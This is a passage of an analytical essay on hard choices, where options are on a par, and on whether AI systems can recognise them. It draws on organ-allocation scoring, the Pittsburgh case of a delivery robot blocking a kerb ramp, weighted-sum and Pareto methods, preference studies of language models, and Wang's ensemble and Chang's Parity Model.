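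Some systems have explicit exchange rates. *Development and clinical implementation of a local automated kidney allocation platform* describes a program that gives a patient 0.1 points for each month of waiting and 5 points for being a child, so being a child counts as much as 50 months of waiting. Patients whose antibodies make almost every donor unsuitable get 16 points, equivalent to more than 13 years of waiting. Urgent cases go to the top whatever their score, so no amount of waiting can outweigh urgency.

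US policymakers have revisited such choices several times. Until February 2020, donated livers went first to patients within fixed regions. *US Population Size and Outcomes of Adults on Liver Transplant Waiting Lists* describes the circles around the donor's hospital that replaced those regions, and the criticism that the circles ignore population. A 150-nautical-mile circle centred on Philadelphia covers the entire mid-Atlantic region, while one centred on Salt Lake City covers mostly thinly populated country. *Inconsistent values and algorithmic fairness* reports that officials approved a six-part composite score for allocating lungs in March 2023.

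Livers were supposed to get a composite score as well. *OPTN's Update on continuous distribution of livers and intestines*, from the network that runs the US transplant system, describes an exercise in which participants rate the importance of one attribute against another. But minutes from OPTN (2025) record that the federal agency overseeing the network had told it to pause the work, so the weights were still undecided in July 2025. For kidneys, *Modernizing the Design Process for US Organ Allocation Policy* describes a simulator that cut the time to simulate a year of allocation from over six hours to about 15 seconds. Researchers used it to simulate thousands of policies and put the results on a website, where committee members can explore far more of the trade-offs but still have to choose between them.

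A choice made in advance may not cover every later case. Laitinen and Sahlgren imagine designers who program a robot always to prefer P to R, although the two are on a par. Under those settings the choice is no longer hard, but the robot may then meet an improved version of R. For example, a delivery company might decide that its robots should take a quiet lane instead of a busy shopping street. The street may be nearly empty on a Sunday morning, and it is unclear whether the decision was meant to cover that case.

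### How a delivery robot gets along a pavement

Delivery robots are small wheeled vehicles that carry meals and groceries over short distances. Schackner (2019), in *After food-delivery robots were benched, Pitt tests putting them back*, describes Starship Technologies' robots as two feet tall and six-wheeled, like rolling coolers. Others are heavier. World Journal's *法規研議中 聖荷西擬允許送貨機器人上路 引發公共安全爭議*, a report on San José's plans to allow delivery robots, lists an empty Coco robot at 100 pounds and one from Serve at 161.

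The robots navigate with cameras, other sensors and GPS. A stored map helps determine their route and where they should wait at crossings, while the sensors let them stop for people or steer round them. The maps can be poor, which International Business Times' *Counting the Collisions* attributes partly to the lack of standard records of pavements, whose width, surface and kerb ramps vary from block to block.

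People also do more of the work than passers-by may realise. Staff could operate the Starship robots in Pittsburgh remotely as they crossed streets, and *Is Robot Labor Labor?* (2026) cites research on the supervision and maintenance these services need. When a remote operator is steering, the operator faces any hard choice. The robot meets the condition about fresh human decisions only when it moves on its own.

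At least four values bear on how a delivery robot should move. Customers want their food on time, pedestrians want to walk without dodging machines, disabled people need a clear way through, and everyone in view of the cameras has an interest in privacy. The same group can have a stake in more than one of these values. Sheri Burns, a disability advocate quoted in World Journal, worries about robots obstructing wheelchairs and walking frames but thinks they could also give people with limited mobility more ways to get groceries.

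*Leveraging Sidewalk Robots for Walkability-Related Analyses* (2025) used a robot to record how pedestrians moved around a university campus. People walked steadily and directly on wide, uncrowded pavements, and often more hesitantly on narrow, crowded ones. A researcher drove the robot by hand and the campus was small, so the results are weak evidence of how people react to a fleet in a city. But they suggest that a robot taking a short cut along a narrow pavement uses space where pedestrians have the least to spare.

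### A kerb ramp in Pittsburgh

On 21 October 2019 Emily Ackerman, a doctoral student at the University of Pittsburgh, was crossing Forbes Avenue in her power wheelchair. She writes on the website of NCDJ, a disability journalism centre, that a Starship robot was stopped on the kerb ramp ahead of her. It did not move as the walk signal ended, and she was still in the street when the traffic light turned green. She got out of the road by climbing the kerb beside the ramp, which can cause a painful jolt and could have left her stuck halfway.

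The university paused testing within two hours of her complaint. The Pitt News' *Pitt pauses testing of Starship robots due to safety concerns* (2019) reported that Starship apologised and blamed a mapping error, since it had meant its robots to wait behind the ramp. After reviewing the robot's camera footage, the company issued a second statement, according to Moss in *Food robot testing has resumed*. This one did not include an apology and said that she had travelled "past the robot without stopping". The two accounts conflict on how much the robot held her up. Starship still changed the map to leave more room at the crossing, and tests resumed that Friday under human supervision.

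If the robot did block the ramp, this was probably an easy choice made badly. Waiting on the ramp might save a few seconds on a delivery, while waiting further back lets a person leave the road before the traffic starts. Even a much faster delivery would not make the ramp a good place to wait. The small-improvement test does not apply, because one option is plainly better, and Starship ranked them the same way in its own instructions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* reserves the term "problem for AI ethics" for cases where we do not readily know what is right. On that usage, the blocked ramp was a serious failure of engineering and planning, but whether to block it was not an ethical problem.

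Ackerman told The Pitt News that she could not see where else a robot could wait without causing the same kind of trouble. At a cramped corner, a robot behind the ramp may be in the way of people walking past. If every waiting place seriously obstructs someone, the company can still avoid that corner, and may well be right to, even if deliveries take longer. The choice becomes hard only if the remaining options have modest drawbacks for different people.

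Most of the other incidents look more like the blocked ramp. Another wheelchair user, Heather Tomko, told The Pitt News that on the same day a robot in the middle of the pavement left her no room to pass. (She also said she couldn't use the service herself, because the robots were too low for her to reach.) The Spoon mentions a third Pittsburgh wheelchair user who reported a similar problem earlier that month. The disability advocate Haben Girma (2020) describes meeting a robot while out with her guide dog and waiting for it to roll away, but it stayed where it was. *Sidewalk robots vs people who need sidewalks*, a Failure First blog post that lists robot accidents, includes a Serve robot that blocked a mobility-scooter user in West Hollywood in September 2025. International Business Times reports that in March 2026 robots from Serve and Coco crashed into bus shelters in Chicago, which they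 clearly should not have done under any theory of value.

Tu reports in *Could delivery robots help pay for better city sidewalks?* that a diner in Miami saw two robots block each other until one backed out. If their deliveries were equally urgent and neither had an easier way back, the choice of which robot should reverse was close to an ordinary tie, and any small difference between them would have been a good enough reason to settle it.

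### Two seconds each

Hard choices are more likely to arise over small delays. Suppose a robot can take either of two streets without changing when the food arrives. On Market Street, forty people would slow down for two seconds each, while on Mill Lane, two people with pushchairs would wait for thirty seconds each. Mill Lane has the smaller total delay, 60 seconds against 80, but Market Street delays each person less.

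Someone might well find neither route better. If two fewer people were walking along Market Street, that route would be slightly better than before, but an undecided person would probably remain undecided, in which case the choice passes the small-improvement test. However, someone who cares only about the total will choose Mill Lane, and someone who always protects the person worst affected will choose Market Street. Wang says that pure utilitarianism and strict priority rules like those associated with John Rawls supposedly involve no hard choices, but that they are exceptions among moral theories. The routes may well be on a par for anyone who thinks that both the total and its distribution matter and that there is no exact rate for trading one against the other.

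Different details can make the choice easy again. If the two people on Mill Lane used wheelchairs and had no other way through, most people would probably send the robot along Market Street. If only five people were on Market Street, that route would be better on both counts.

The choice of street matters very little on a single trip, and either would be fine. However, a company writes a rule for a fleet, and CBS News' *Chicago delivery robot pilot program expansion opposed by majority of Lakeview East* reports that Serve had 50 robots in Chicago. A rule that always minimises total delay could make the same few people on Mill Lane wait every day. A rule that alternates between the streets would share the delays more evenly but increase the total. The company must choose between these patterns of delay, which no robot does on a single trip, and that choice may be hard even though each trip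 is trivial.

Laitinen and Sahlgren mention a robot that stops and phones its user when it faces a hard choice. A delivery robot that did this on a pavement would block someone's way during the call. Its user would be the customer waiting for the delivery, who is an odd person to ask how strangers should share the inconvenience.

There is little evidence on how such delays are distributed among people. *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By* (2026), a study in which researchers walked with robots in crowded streets, reviews earlier work. Some researchers have tested whether people comply with robots, mostly in controlled settings. Others have observed robots in public, interviewed residents and analysed videos, and found that people respond in varied and sometimes subtle ways. Such work helps a designer predict who will step aside. To compare two rules, the designer would also need to know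 how often the same people step aside and how doing so affects them.

Opinion surveys measure support for delivery robots, not whether the choice about them is hard. When the Chicago alderman Daniel La Spata asked residents about expanding the service in his ward, more than 750 people replied, and CBS News reports that nearly 84 per cent strongly opposed the robots. People chose whether to respond, so the figure may not represent the ward. Carlotta Trevino, a Chicago resident who likes the robots, told CBS News that they stop for people and move out of the way, though she regretted that they take someone's job. Neither strong opposition nor disagreement among residents shows that the choice is hard, since people on both sides may find it easy.

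### The same cameras

Privacy also conflicts with the other values, though less visibly, because the robot needs its cameras to avoid people. Starship used the footage to dispute Ackerman's account, and someone injured by a robot could use it to support a claim. Deleting footage quickly protects the privacy of passers-by, but it also destroys evidence that a pedestrian may need.

Tu reports that Coco's robots can send data about obstacles, such as badly parked scooters, to a navigation app for blind and partially sighted people. Coco says the data it collects is "completely anonymized". If that is true, sharing a scooter's position barely affects the privacy of passers-by, and the choice is easy. It is less clear whether the company should keep detailed video to improve the maps. Better maps might prevent another blocked ramp, but the video would show many people who never agreed to appear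 in it. A designer might reasonably find neither a short nor a long retention period better, and one extra day might not change that. The company has to choose a period before it deploys the robots.

### What cities have decided

City governments make some of these choices for the companies. MyJoyOnline's *'We had to get out of the way'* reports that Toronto has kept robots off its pavements since 2021 and that San Francisco confines them to less busy areas. In Glendale, California, the council was considering a temporary ban after robots appeared without warning. One councillor had seen a "stand-off" between a robot and an elderly person, and wanted accessibility standards and limits on robots in busy pedestrian areas. San José has let two companies operate under informal agreements while officials draft rules on permits, insurance and liability. World Journal expected those rules in autumn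 2026.

A city that bans delivery robots doesn't have to weigh one pedestrian's delay against another's, but customers lose whatever the robots offer, including customers who find it hard to get to a shop. A ban may still be right where pavements are narrow. Santa Monica has 50 to 100 Coco robots, and the official who manages the programme told Tu that complaints were rare, so the balance may differ between cities. However, complaints are a rough guide, since people who step aside for a few seconds seldom report it.

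According to CBS News' *Chicago Ald. Daniel La Spata seeks feedback about rolling delivery robots*, Chicago licensed Coco in November 2024, Serve started in September 2025, and the city's delivery robot trial ends in May 2027 unless the city council acts. Officials want to find out whether robots can safely replace vehicle trips "without inconveniencing other sidewalk users". Read literally, this allows no trade-off, and the robots would fail if a single pedestrian had to step aside. If officials mean "without inconveniencing them too much", they have to say how much inconvenience is acceptable for each vehicle trip saved, and who may bear it.

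## Why do present systems treat hard choices as easy?

However much inconvenience Chicago decides is acceptable, the robots' planning software will need the answer as a number. The usual way to supply one is scalarisation, which combines several objectives into a single score, most often by a weighted sum. The software then chooses the option with the highest score. Wang argues that systems built this way cannot distinguish a hard choice from an easy one or a tie. He calls this the identification problem and argues that the obvious alternatives don't help.

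### One number per route

Suppose a robot can take route P, a direct but crowded street, or route R, a quieter detour. Its designers score each route out of 10 for punctuality and for keeping clear of pedestrians. P scores 9 and 4, and R scores 5 and 8. With equal weights, the totals are

P: 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 4 = 6.5

R: 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 8 = 6.5

so the routes tie. If a change to the traffic lights raises P's punctuality score to 9.2, its total rises to 6.6 and the robot takes P every time. A person comparing the routes might also start without a favourite, but find that saving a few seconds on P makes no difference. For her the routes were never tied, and the choice is still hard after the change. The formula cannot represent her view in either case.

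Even ties are rare. If the designers had given punctuality a weight of 51 per cent, P would have won from the start, by 6.55 to 6.47. A narrow margin is not a reliable sign of a hard choice either. The improved P leads R by 0.1, which may mean nothing, but it leads the original P by the same margin and is in fact better than the original.

A different formula could change which route wins, but the result, like any single score, could still only rank the routes or tie them. If the designers multiplied the two scores, R would win by 40 to 36 and stay ahead after the change to the traffic lights. Wang concludes that if scalarisation can solve a problem, the problem was by definition not hard.

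Goodman extends the argument to machine learning as a whole. In supervised learning, a program learns from examples to predict something, and training reduces a number that measures its error. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to increase a number called the reward. According to the computer scientist Rich Sutton's "reward hypothesis", all goals and purposes can be understood as maximising the expected total reward. Goodman thinks hard choices refute the hypothesis and will therefore elude AI however far the technology advances.

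That conclusion seems too broad, because a program trained to reduce a single number does not have to score the options. It could learn to sort pairs of routes into "P is better", "R is better", "equal" and "hard", and the number reduced in training would be its error rate. Goodman's argument does apply to systems that choose by scoring each option, such as the planner in a self-driving car.

### Keeping both routes, and measuring hesitation

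Designers can avoid weights by asking only which options are Pareto-optimal. An option is Pareto-optimal if no other available option does better on one objective without doing worse on another. Options P and R both qualify, since P is more punctual and R keeps further from pedestrians. This seems like an improvement on weights, because a program that lists both doesn't claim that either is better.

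But many easy choices also pass this filter. Suppose a third route, Q, scores 9.1 for punctuality and 0 for keeping clear of pedestrians, because it goes past a school gate as the children come out. Q is the fastest, so it is also Pareto-optimal, although hardly anyone would choose it over P. Wang gives the example of a choice between preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake. If cake counts as an objective, both options are Pareto-optimal.

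Tied routes also stay on the Pareto-optimal list. Someone who would always trade a point of punctuality for a point of clearance considers P and R exactly equal, while someone with no fixed rate may find the choice hard. Both would agree that the two routes are Pareto-optimal, so the list is the same whether the choice is hard, easy or a tie.

Wang accepts that Pareto methods are not meant to make this distinction. Engineers generally use them to discard options that are worse all round, as the liver researchers did with their trade-off curves. He objects that no later step does so either. Either someone weights the remaining options, which brings back the problem with scalarisation, or someone chooses from the list.

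It may seem more promising to look for hesitation. Many learning systems assign a probability to each action, and entropy measures how evenly the probabilities are spread. For actions with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, it is

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …).

A system that chooses P and R with equal probability has an entropy of 1 bit, the maximum for two actions. If the probabilities are 90 and 10 per cent, the entropy falls to about 0.47 bits. Perplexity, a related measure, shows the uncertainty in a language model's prediction of the next piece of text.

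Wang objects that high entropy has several possible causes. A robot might choose each route half the time because the routes are equally good, because rain on its cameras prevents it from estimating the crowds, or because the choice is hard. Better cameras would help only in the second case. A choice can also be hard when entropy is low. If training rewards the robot for the higher total, it may learn to take the improved P almost every time, even though people still find neither route better.

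### Learning from people's choices

Engineers don't have to set the weights by hand, since a program can learn from what people choose. Developers of language models commonly show annotators two answers to the same question, ask which is better, and train a reward model to predict the replies. They then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, set out the usual formula, known as the Bradley–Terry–Luce model. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards for two answers, the probability that an annotator prefers A is

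1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

Applied to Chang's desserts, this formula rules out the pattern that the small-improvement test looks for. Suppose a diner picks the pie over the sorbet half the time, so both get the same reward. If she picks pie with cream over plain pie nine times in ten, the pie with cream gets a reward about 2.2 higher (the natural logarithm of 9). The formula then predicts that she will also pick the pie with cream over the sorbet nine times in ten. If she still picks the sorbet over the pie with cream half the time, no set of rewards can match all three figures. Training finds the rewards that fit best and treats the remaining error as noise.

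The problem often starts with how annotators are asked for their preferences. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) observes that people who collect preference data tend to overlook incomparability and make respondents choose anyway. Respondents may then choose differently each time they are asked. Or they may discard the clearly inferior options and pick from the rest by some secondary criterion, often partly at random, and the data doesn't distinguish such a pick from a preference.

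Buyl and colleagues study alignment discretion, meaning how much is left to annotators' judgment. They imagine a user who feels tired and has trouble concentrating. One reply tells the user to see a doctor at once and mentions diabetes and brain tumours, another assures the user of good health and recommends rest, and a third suggests a doctor in a reassuring tone. An annotator's favourite depends on how she ranks accuracy, referral to experts and reducing anxiety. In two datasets of safety comparisons, Buyl and colleagues found that annotators had a great deal of discretion and often used it arbitrarily. Reward models trained on the annotators' choices could closely reproduce their priorities, but the language models trained with those reward models did not necessarily do so.

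This is good evidence that unstated value judgments enter the training data, but Wang points out that conflicts between principles are not the same as hard choices. If one basket has more apples and another has more oranges, a principle of maximising apples conflicts with a principle of maximising oranges, but a shopper may still clearly prefer one basket. The measure of discretion identifies cases in which annotators had to weigh principles against each other, including those in which the weighing was easy.

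Written principles also have to be weighed against one another. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, a language model criticises and compares answers using a list of principles. Buyl and colleagues quote the company's explanation that the model draws one principle at a time, so training uses each principle many times but never all of them at once. The balance between principles then depends on the training as a whole. Wang regards this as scalarisation (combining several objectives into a single score) carried out in advance.

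Some programs reason explicitly about ethics. Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson have built programs that learn from ethicists' judgments how to balance duties such as preventing harm and respecting a patient's autonomy. If such a program learns a weight for each duty and adds up the results, it has the same limitation as the route planner, even if every judgment came from an expert. A set of weights cannot represent an ethicist's view that neither course of action is better and that the two are not equal.

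### From measurements to values

The two-route example took the scores for granted. Laitinen and Sahlgren raise a separate problem about how a machine gets from features it can measure, such as seconds and metres, to how good an option is. They accept that two options with exactly the same relevant features, in the same circumstances, must be equally good. But the size of a difference in features is a poor guide to the size of a difference in value. They give five reasons, which also apply to pavements:

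- Returns diminish. A tenth car adds much less to a person's life than the first, and a fifth metre of clearance matters less to a pedestrian than the first.
- The value of a whole may not be the sum of the values of its parts. A machine with one part missing may be worthless, and a clear pavement with one blocked kerb ramp may be useless to someone in a wheelchair.
- Context can change the value of a feature. Lying is usually bad but can be good in a bluffing game, and a robot that stands still may be considerate on a wide pavement and dangerous on a ramp.
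- Some values have thresholds. A person in Gothenburg is no less in Sweden than a person in Stockholm. Once a gap is wide enough for a wheelchair, a few more centimetres may add little, while a few centimetres less make it useless.
- Some judgments depend on the kind of thing. A small elephant is bigger than a big flea, and a quick furniture delivery may take longer than a slow delivery of hot soup.

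Designers can deal with some of these complications. A curve can represent diminishing returns, and a large enough model may learn thresholds and effects of context if its training data include people's evaluations as well as measurements. Laitinen and Sahlgren call for such data. They also stress that these complications would remain even if no choice were hard. P and R could still be on a par even if every score were perfect.

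Chang has made a related but stronger criticism. Cheng's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium* reports a talk that Chang gave in Oxford in February 2025 about two mistakes in the design of AI. One is to assume that a machine can achieve something valuable in many different circumstances by pursuing a proxy that is not itself a value. For example, a hiring program might look for the best candidate by matching CVs against those of current employees. It may then mark down good applicants because they don't resemble those employees.

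The other mistake is to ignore hard choices when purposes conflict. Developers assign weights to several criteria, check a sample of the results, and adjust the weights until the results seem acceptable. This can correct obvious errors. But if the sample contains hard choices, several sets of weights may give acceptable results, and the developers' choice among them then looks like a technical decision.

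Chang argues that the nature of value means proxies must fail over a wide enough range of circumstances, and that more data and computing power therefore won't solve the problem. The CV example doesn't establish this, since a better proxy, such as performance in a trial task, might avoid that failure. If value depends on features in the way Laitinen and Sahlgren accept, some rule connects the two, however complicated. Chang needs to show that no machine could learn a good enough version of that rule. Laitinen and Sahlgren's five complications make this plausible for simple proxies but don't prove it for every model.

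### Language models that have to answer A or B

Wang concedes that his argument about scores may not apply directly to language models, which he thinks only play the part of someone choosing. An advanced model can describe the choice between Lisbon and Barcelona as hard and give reasons for choosing each city, but Wang doesn't think this means it faces the choice. Many researchers treat models' answers as evidence of preferences. Wang replies that their studies don't show that models can identify hard choices, because the studies don't distinguish hard choices from ties or uncertainty.

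In *Utility Engineering*, the best-known study of this kind, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They asked 23 language models which of two outcomes they would prefer, varying the order and repeating the questions. From the answers they estimated a utility for each outcome, with some random variation around an average. The larger the model, the better these utilities predicted its choices. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which the model preferred A to B, B to C and C to A.

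The utilities also imply exchange rates. Those estimated for GPT-4o give one life in Japan about the same value as ten in the United States, although a model's answer to a direct question may contradict such a preference.

Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that an agent might have gaps in its preferences, meaning pairs of outcomes it hasn't decided between. But their prompt told the models to respond with only "A" or "B", so a model had no way to report a gap. They used decisiveness as an indicator of completeness, measuring how confidently and consistently a model picked the same outcome when the wording changed. Larger models were more decisive, but consistent answers don't rule out gaps. A person who can't decide between Lisbon and Barcelona but has to reply "A" or "B" could also answer consistently, perhaps by always naming the cheaper city.

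*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found near-perfect completeness in most models when they had to choose with a single token, the unit of text that a model produces at each step. Yet most of the open-weight models, whose developers publish their parameters, favoured whichever option came first, and some models treated two identical investment portfolios differently. A definite answer can therefore reflect the layout of the question, and the researchers had to correct for this before estimating any preferences.

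A single utility function may not be the best description of a model's preferences. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) tested seven models on four tasks and found that a mixture of several rankings often explained inconsistent choices better than a single utility function. This resembles Hájek and Rabinowicz's account, on which a choice is hard when permissible rankings disagree. The resemblance is limited because a ranking that helps to predict a model's answers need not be one that anybody should accept. But if the finding holds up, averaging the answers into one utility function hides the kind of disagreement that might indicate a hard choice.

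In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) gave nine models pairs of patients who needed the same kidney. In one experiment the patients differed in age, drinking and number of dependants, and each model went through the same 14 pairs 60 times. About 17 per cent of people's answers went against the majority, compared with between 0.2 and 6.2 per cent for the eight models whose figures the paper lists. This comparison is a little unfair to the models, since it sets repeated runs of one model against answers from different people. When offered a way to avoid choosing, such as flipping a coin, the models rarely took it, while people took it more often.

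A newer study offers contrary evidence. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) tested 12 models on cases in which one patient's drinking, smoking, drug use or diet may have contributed to the illness. The models could give the treatment to either patient or have the decision made at random. They mostly chose the random option, while most people favoured the patient without the harmful habit. Letting the models reason at length made them, if anything, more likely to choose the random option.

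The studies used different models and cases, so they don't contradict each other directly. The newer models' preference for chance also doesn't show that they identified a hard choice, because a coin flip can settle either a hard choice or a tie. Their answers matched people's in treating patients as responsible for their habits, but treated it as unfair to allocate treatment on that basis. If the habit is irrelevant and nothing else separates the patients, the patients have equal claims, and a lottery is a standard way to break a tie.

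Tests with an explicit third answer have the same problem. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) includes an example question about which of two actions is morally better, and the allowed answers are "A, B, or Indifferent". "Indifferent" describes a tie, so someone who finds the choice hard has no accurate answer.

In *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026) tested whether models notice when the information given doesn't determine which option a person prefers. They described a person's preferences over single items and asked which of two bundles that person would prefer. Suppose someone ranks 21 desserts, and one bundle contains only the top dessert while the other contains the remaining 20. The ranking doesn't settle which bundle that person would prefer. In cases like this, all four models tested, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet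 4.5, almost always chose the bundle with the best single item, even when the other was 20 times as large, and seldom mentioned that their choice rested on an assumption.

Offering the answer "there is not enough information to decide" helped on some tasks, but on another kind of comparison it led Claude to choose that answer even when it had enough information. Letting the models write code didn't help with the bundles, because they built the same assumption into their programs. These questions concern missing information about someone else's preferences, so they don't test hard choices as such. But a shopping agent that fills the gaps this way would still misrepresent a customer with no settled preference between the bundles.

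*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) describes a more discriminating test. A model plays an agent under time pressure, such as one monitoring a developing chemical leak, and can act or wait for a human. The test pairs each dilemma with a version in which everyone affected agrees on one option and the agent has explicit permission to take it. An agent that waits in both versions may be cautious, but it has not distinguished a dilemma from an easy case. To detect hard choices, the test would also need a version with a small improvement to one option. Even then, an agent that still waited might be uncertain, which is why Wang thinks choices alone can never identify a hard choice.

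### What follows if machines miss hard choices

Wang criticises Chang and Goodman for not explaining why a machine should recognise hard choices, and gives three reasons of his own.

His "blockage problem" concerns alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in accordance with human intentions and values. If all ethics experts agreed on which values matter on the road and were certain about them, but also agreed that no exact weights are correct, they would judge some choices between speed and safety to be hard. A planner that needs exact weights cannot treat those choices as hard, so it would be misaligned with the experts even though they have no doubts or disagreements.

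How much this matters in practice depends on what the machine does. If the experts consider routes P and R both acceptable, they have no reason to object when a robot takes P. But they could reasonably object if the company called P ethically better.

The untrustworthiness problem starts from Sartre's student. If he had chosen easily between his mother and the Free French, we would suspect that something was wrong with him. Wang thinks we may feel a similar suspicion towards a machine that never finds such a choice hard, and that this matters if we want machines to decide for us. This seems the weakest of his reasons. The student's ease would disturb us because it suggests that he doesn't love his mother or care about the war, but we don't expect a route planner to have such feelings. A machine that appeared to agonise might also lead people to trust it more than they should.

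The unreliability problem is that a record of a choice doesn't show how the person arrived at it. A traveller who chose Lisbon may have preferred it from the start, picked it arbitrarily, or come to prefer it after deliberating, so a system trained on such records cannot learn what she values. Goodman makes a similar objection to the computer scientist Stuart Russell's proposal that machines should learn human values by observing choices. Wang doubts that letting respondents answer "incommensurable" would be enough, because most of them don't have the concept and a small group of trained experts would not be representative.

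Errors of this kind can spread to easy choices. Suppose 1,000 people find neither P nor R better, and 600 of them pick P because it is at the top of the screen. A reward model trained on these choices will score P higher. If it does so by giving more weight to punctuality, it may give punctuality too much weight everywhere, and a robot that uses the model may go down a crowded street when almost everyone would have chosen the detour.

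Wang concedes that ordinary software has made decisions for people for decades without recognising hard choices, and he thinks it would be a double standard to hold this defect against AI alone. He also accepts that designers may sometimes want a machine that ignores hard choices, particularly when it has to act fast. But he thinks the defect is more serious in AI systems because they often have more general tasks and less direct supervision.

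Learned systems can also make the exchange rates harder to find. A doctor who disagrees with the points the kidney program gives children can look them up. Nobody chose GPT-4o's apparent exchange rate between Japanese and American lives, and Mazeika and colleagues needed a large set of forced choices to estimate it.

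## Can a machine be built to recognise a hard choice?

A single set of weights cannot represent a hard choice, but several sets can, as long as the program doesn't average them. Wang's proposed design starts from Hájek and Rabinowicz's idea that a choice is hard when it is permissible to rank the options either way. They compare a person facing such a choice to a jury whose members disagree, and Wang turns each juror into a separate scoring model. Engineers already combine models this way and call the result an ensemble, but they usually let the models vote to get a more accurate answer. Wang requires unanimity instead, because he wants to find out whether the models disagree.

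### Several scores for each route

Wang's ensemble works as follows:

1. Designers build several scoring models with the same objectives but slightly different weights. Each set of weights is one permissible way of trading the objectives off.
2. Every model scores every option.
3. If all the models put the same option first, the program prefers that option.
4. If every model gives the options equal scores, the program treats them as tied.
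5. If the models put different options first, the program flags the choice as hard.

Take the delivery robot's two routes again. P, the direct but crowded street, scores 9 for punctuality and 4 for keeping clear of pedestrians, while R, the quiet detour, scores 5 and 8. Suppose any weight on punctuality from 0.4 to 0.6 is permissible, and clearance gets the rest. If w is the weight on punctuality, the totals are

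P: 9w + 4(1 − w) = 4 + 5w

R: 5w + 8(1 − w) = 8 − 3w.

| Route | Punctuality, clearance | Total at w = 0.4 | Total at w = 0.6 | Compared with R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 5, 8 | 6.8 | 6.2 | |
| P | 9, 4 | 6.0 | 7.0 | Hard |
| P with faster lights | 9.2, 4 | 6.08 | 7.12 | Hard |
| P with more room | 9, 6 | 7.2 | 7.8 | P is better |

R has the higher total at one end of the range and P at the other, so the program flags the choice as hard. Faster traffic lights would raise P's total at every weight, but R's would still be higher at 0.4, so the pair passes the small-improvement test. If the city widens the pavement and P's clearance score rises to 6, P has the higher total at every weight and the choice becomes easy. The program only has to check the two ends of the range because each total changes linearly with the weight.

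Some improvements cannot settle the choice, however large they are. Even a perfect 10 for punctuality would give P only 6.4 at a weight of 0.4, so R would still win at that weight. Designers should ask people whether they agree with this result, because it follows from the range of weights and not from anything anyone has said about these streets.

The ensemble also rejects some options that a Pareto filter keeps. Route Q, the fast one past the school gate, scores 9.1 and 0, so it totals between 3.6 and 5.5, less than P at every permissible weight. Q would match P only if punctuality had a weight of about 98 per cent. A Pareto filter keeps Q because it is in effect an ensemble that permits every weight from 0 to 1.

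Ties are rare in this design. With two objectives and at least two different weights, the models can all give two routes the same score only if the routes have the same punctuality and the same clearance. If someone considers P and R exactly equal, the program can represent that view only by narrowing the range of weights to the single value 0.5.

Wang presents the ensemble as a conceptual exploration and hasn't tested it. He expects it to be slower and more expensive than a single model. For a weighted sum, the extra computation is trivial because the program calculates two totals instead of one. It could be large if every juror is a neural network that engineers must train and run separately.

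### Disagreement and ignorance

Robust optimisation, an established engineering method, also works with a range of weights. In its usual form it picks the option whose worst score is highest. R's worst total is 6.2 and P's is 6.0, so the robot would take R and nobody would learn that the choice was hard. Wang's main objection to treating the two methods as the same is that engineers using robust optimisation assume one weight is correct but don't know which, whereas the ensemble is based on the assumption that no single weight is correct, even for people who know everything relevant.

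The robot may also be uncertain about the facts. If rain on the cameras means that P's clearance score could be either 4 or 6, the choice is hard at 4 and easy at 6. An ensemble that varies only the weights will use whichever score the cameras supply and won't reveal this uncertainty. If its members also estimate the crowds differently, they may disagree because of their weights or their estimates. Designers can separate the two causes by varying the estimates while the weights are fixed, then varying the weights while the estimates are fixed. Another look at the street can resolve disagreement about the crowds, but not about how much they matter.

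### Chang's Parity Model

Chang calls her own design the Parity Model, and the talk Cheng describes sets out two of its main features. First, the program should mostly process values themselves instead of measurable stand-ins. For a delivery robot, an input might be "leaves comfortable room to pass" instead of a width in metres. Second, Chang wants many small programs instead of one general one, with one for each distinct normative problem rather than each practical task. So choosing a nurse and choosing an accountant might need one program or two, depending on whether the same values matter in the same way in both choices.

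A robot has no sensor for a feature like comfortable room, so a person has to supply the judgment or another model has to learn it from people's judgments. Both options would still improve on a bare measurement, but they move the difficulty Chang sees in proxies to an earlier stage.

The program's third feature is that it can output "on a par" as well as "A is better", "B is better" and "equal". When the options are on a par, it stops and a person decides. The Dartmouth's *Oxford professor Ruth Chang discusses AI and human values* (2024) reports that the person can either "commit" to an option, which also influences the machine's later choices, or "drift" into it, which affects only the present choice. Chang accepts that leaving these decisions to people would prevent machines from becoming fully autonomous, and regards that as an advantage.

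In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang distinguishes parity from uncertainty, incomparability and vagueness by what a machine may do in each case. She thinks that when options are on a par, how they relate to each other never makes it permissible to toss a coin, whereas in the other three cases it does not rule this out. There may still be outside reasons to toss a coin between options on a par, such as saving time, so even on Chang's view a robot blocking a pavement might have a good reason to pick a route at random.

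This distinction makes the machine's task harder than the one Wang sets. His ensemble flags a pair when permissible weights disagree, but Hájek and Rabinowicz concede that the same disagreement can describe vagueness. A machine following Chang would have to distinguish vague cases from hard choices, because it could settle a vague case by tossing a coin but would have to refer a hard choice to a person. Her test is whether the question still seems open after someone has stipulated an answer, and no set of scores contains that information. The ensemble is good enough for a designer who doesn't mind calling a person in both cases.

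In *Ruth Chang* (2026), an interview with the student newspaper Cherwell, Chang compares parity with equality. She thinks that if engineers had built models that could only rank one option as better or worse than another, they would obviously change them to allow for ties, and that they should do the same for parity, whatever the cost. The comparison supports adding parity as an output, but how much to spend on it depends on what goes wrong without it. A program that can't report ties may do little harm, since either of two equal options will do.

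### What has been built

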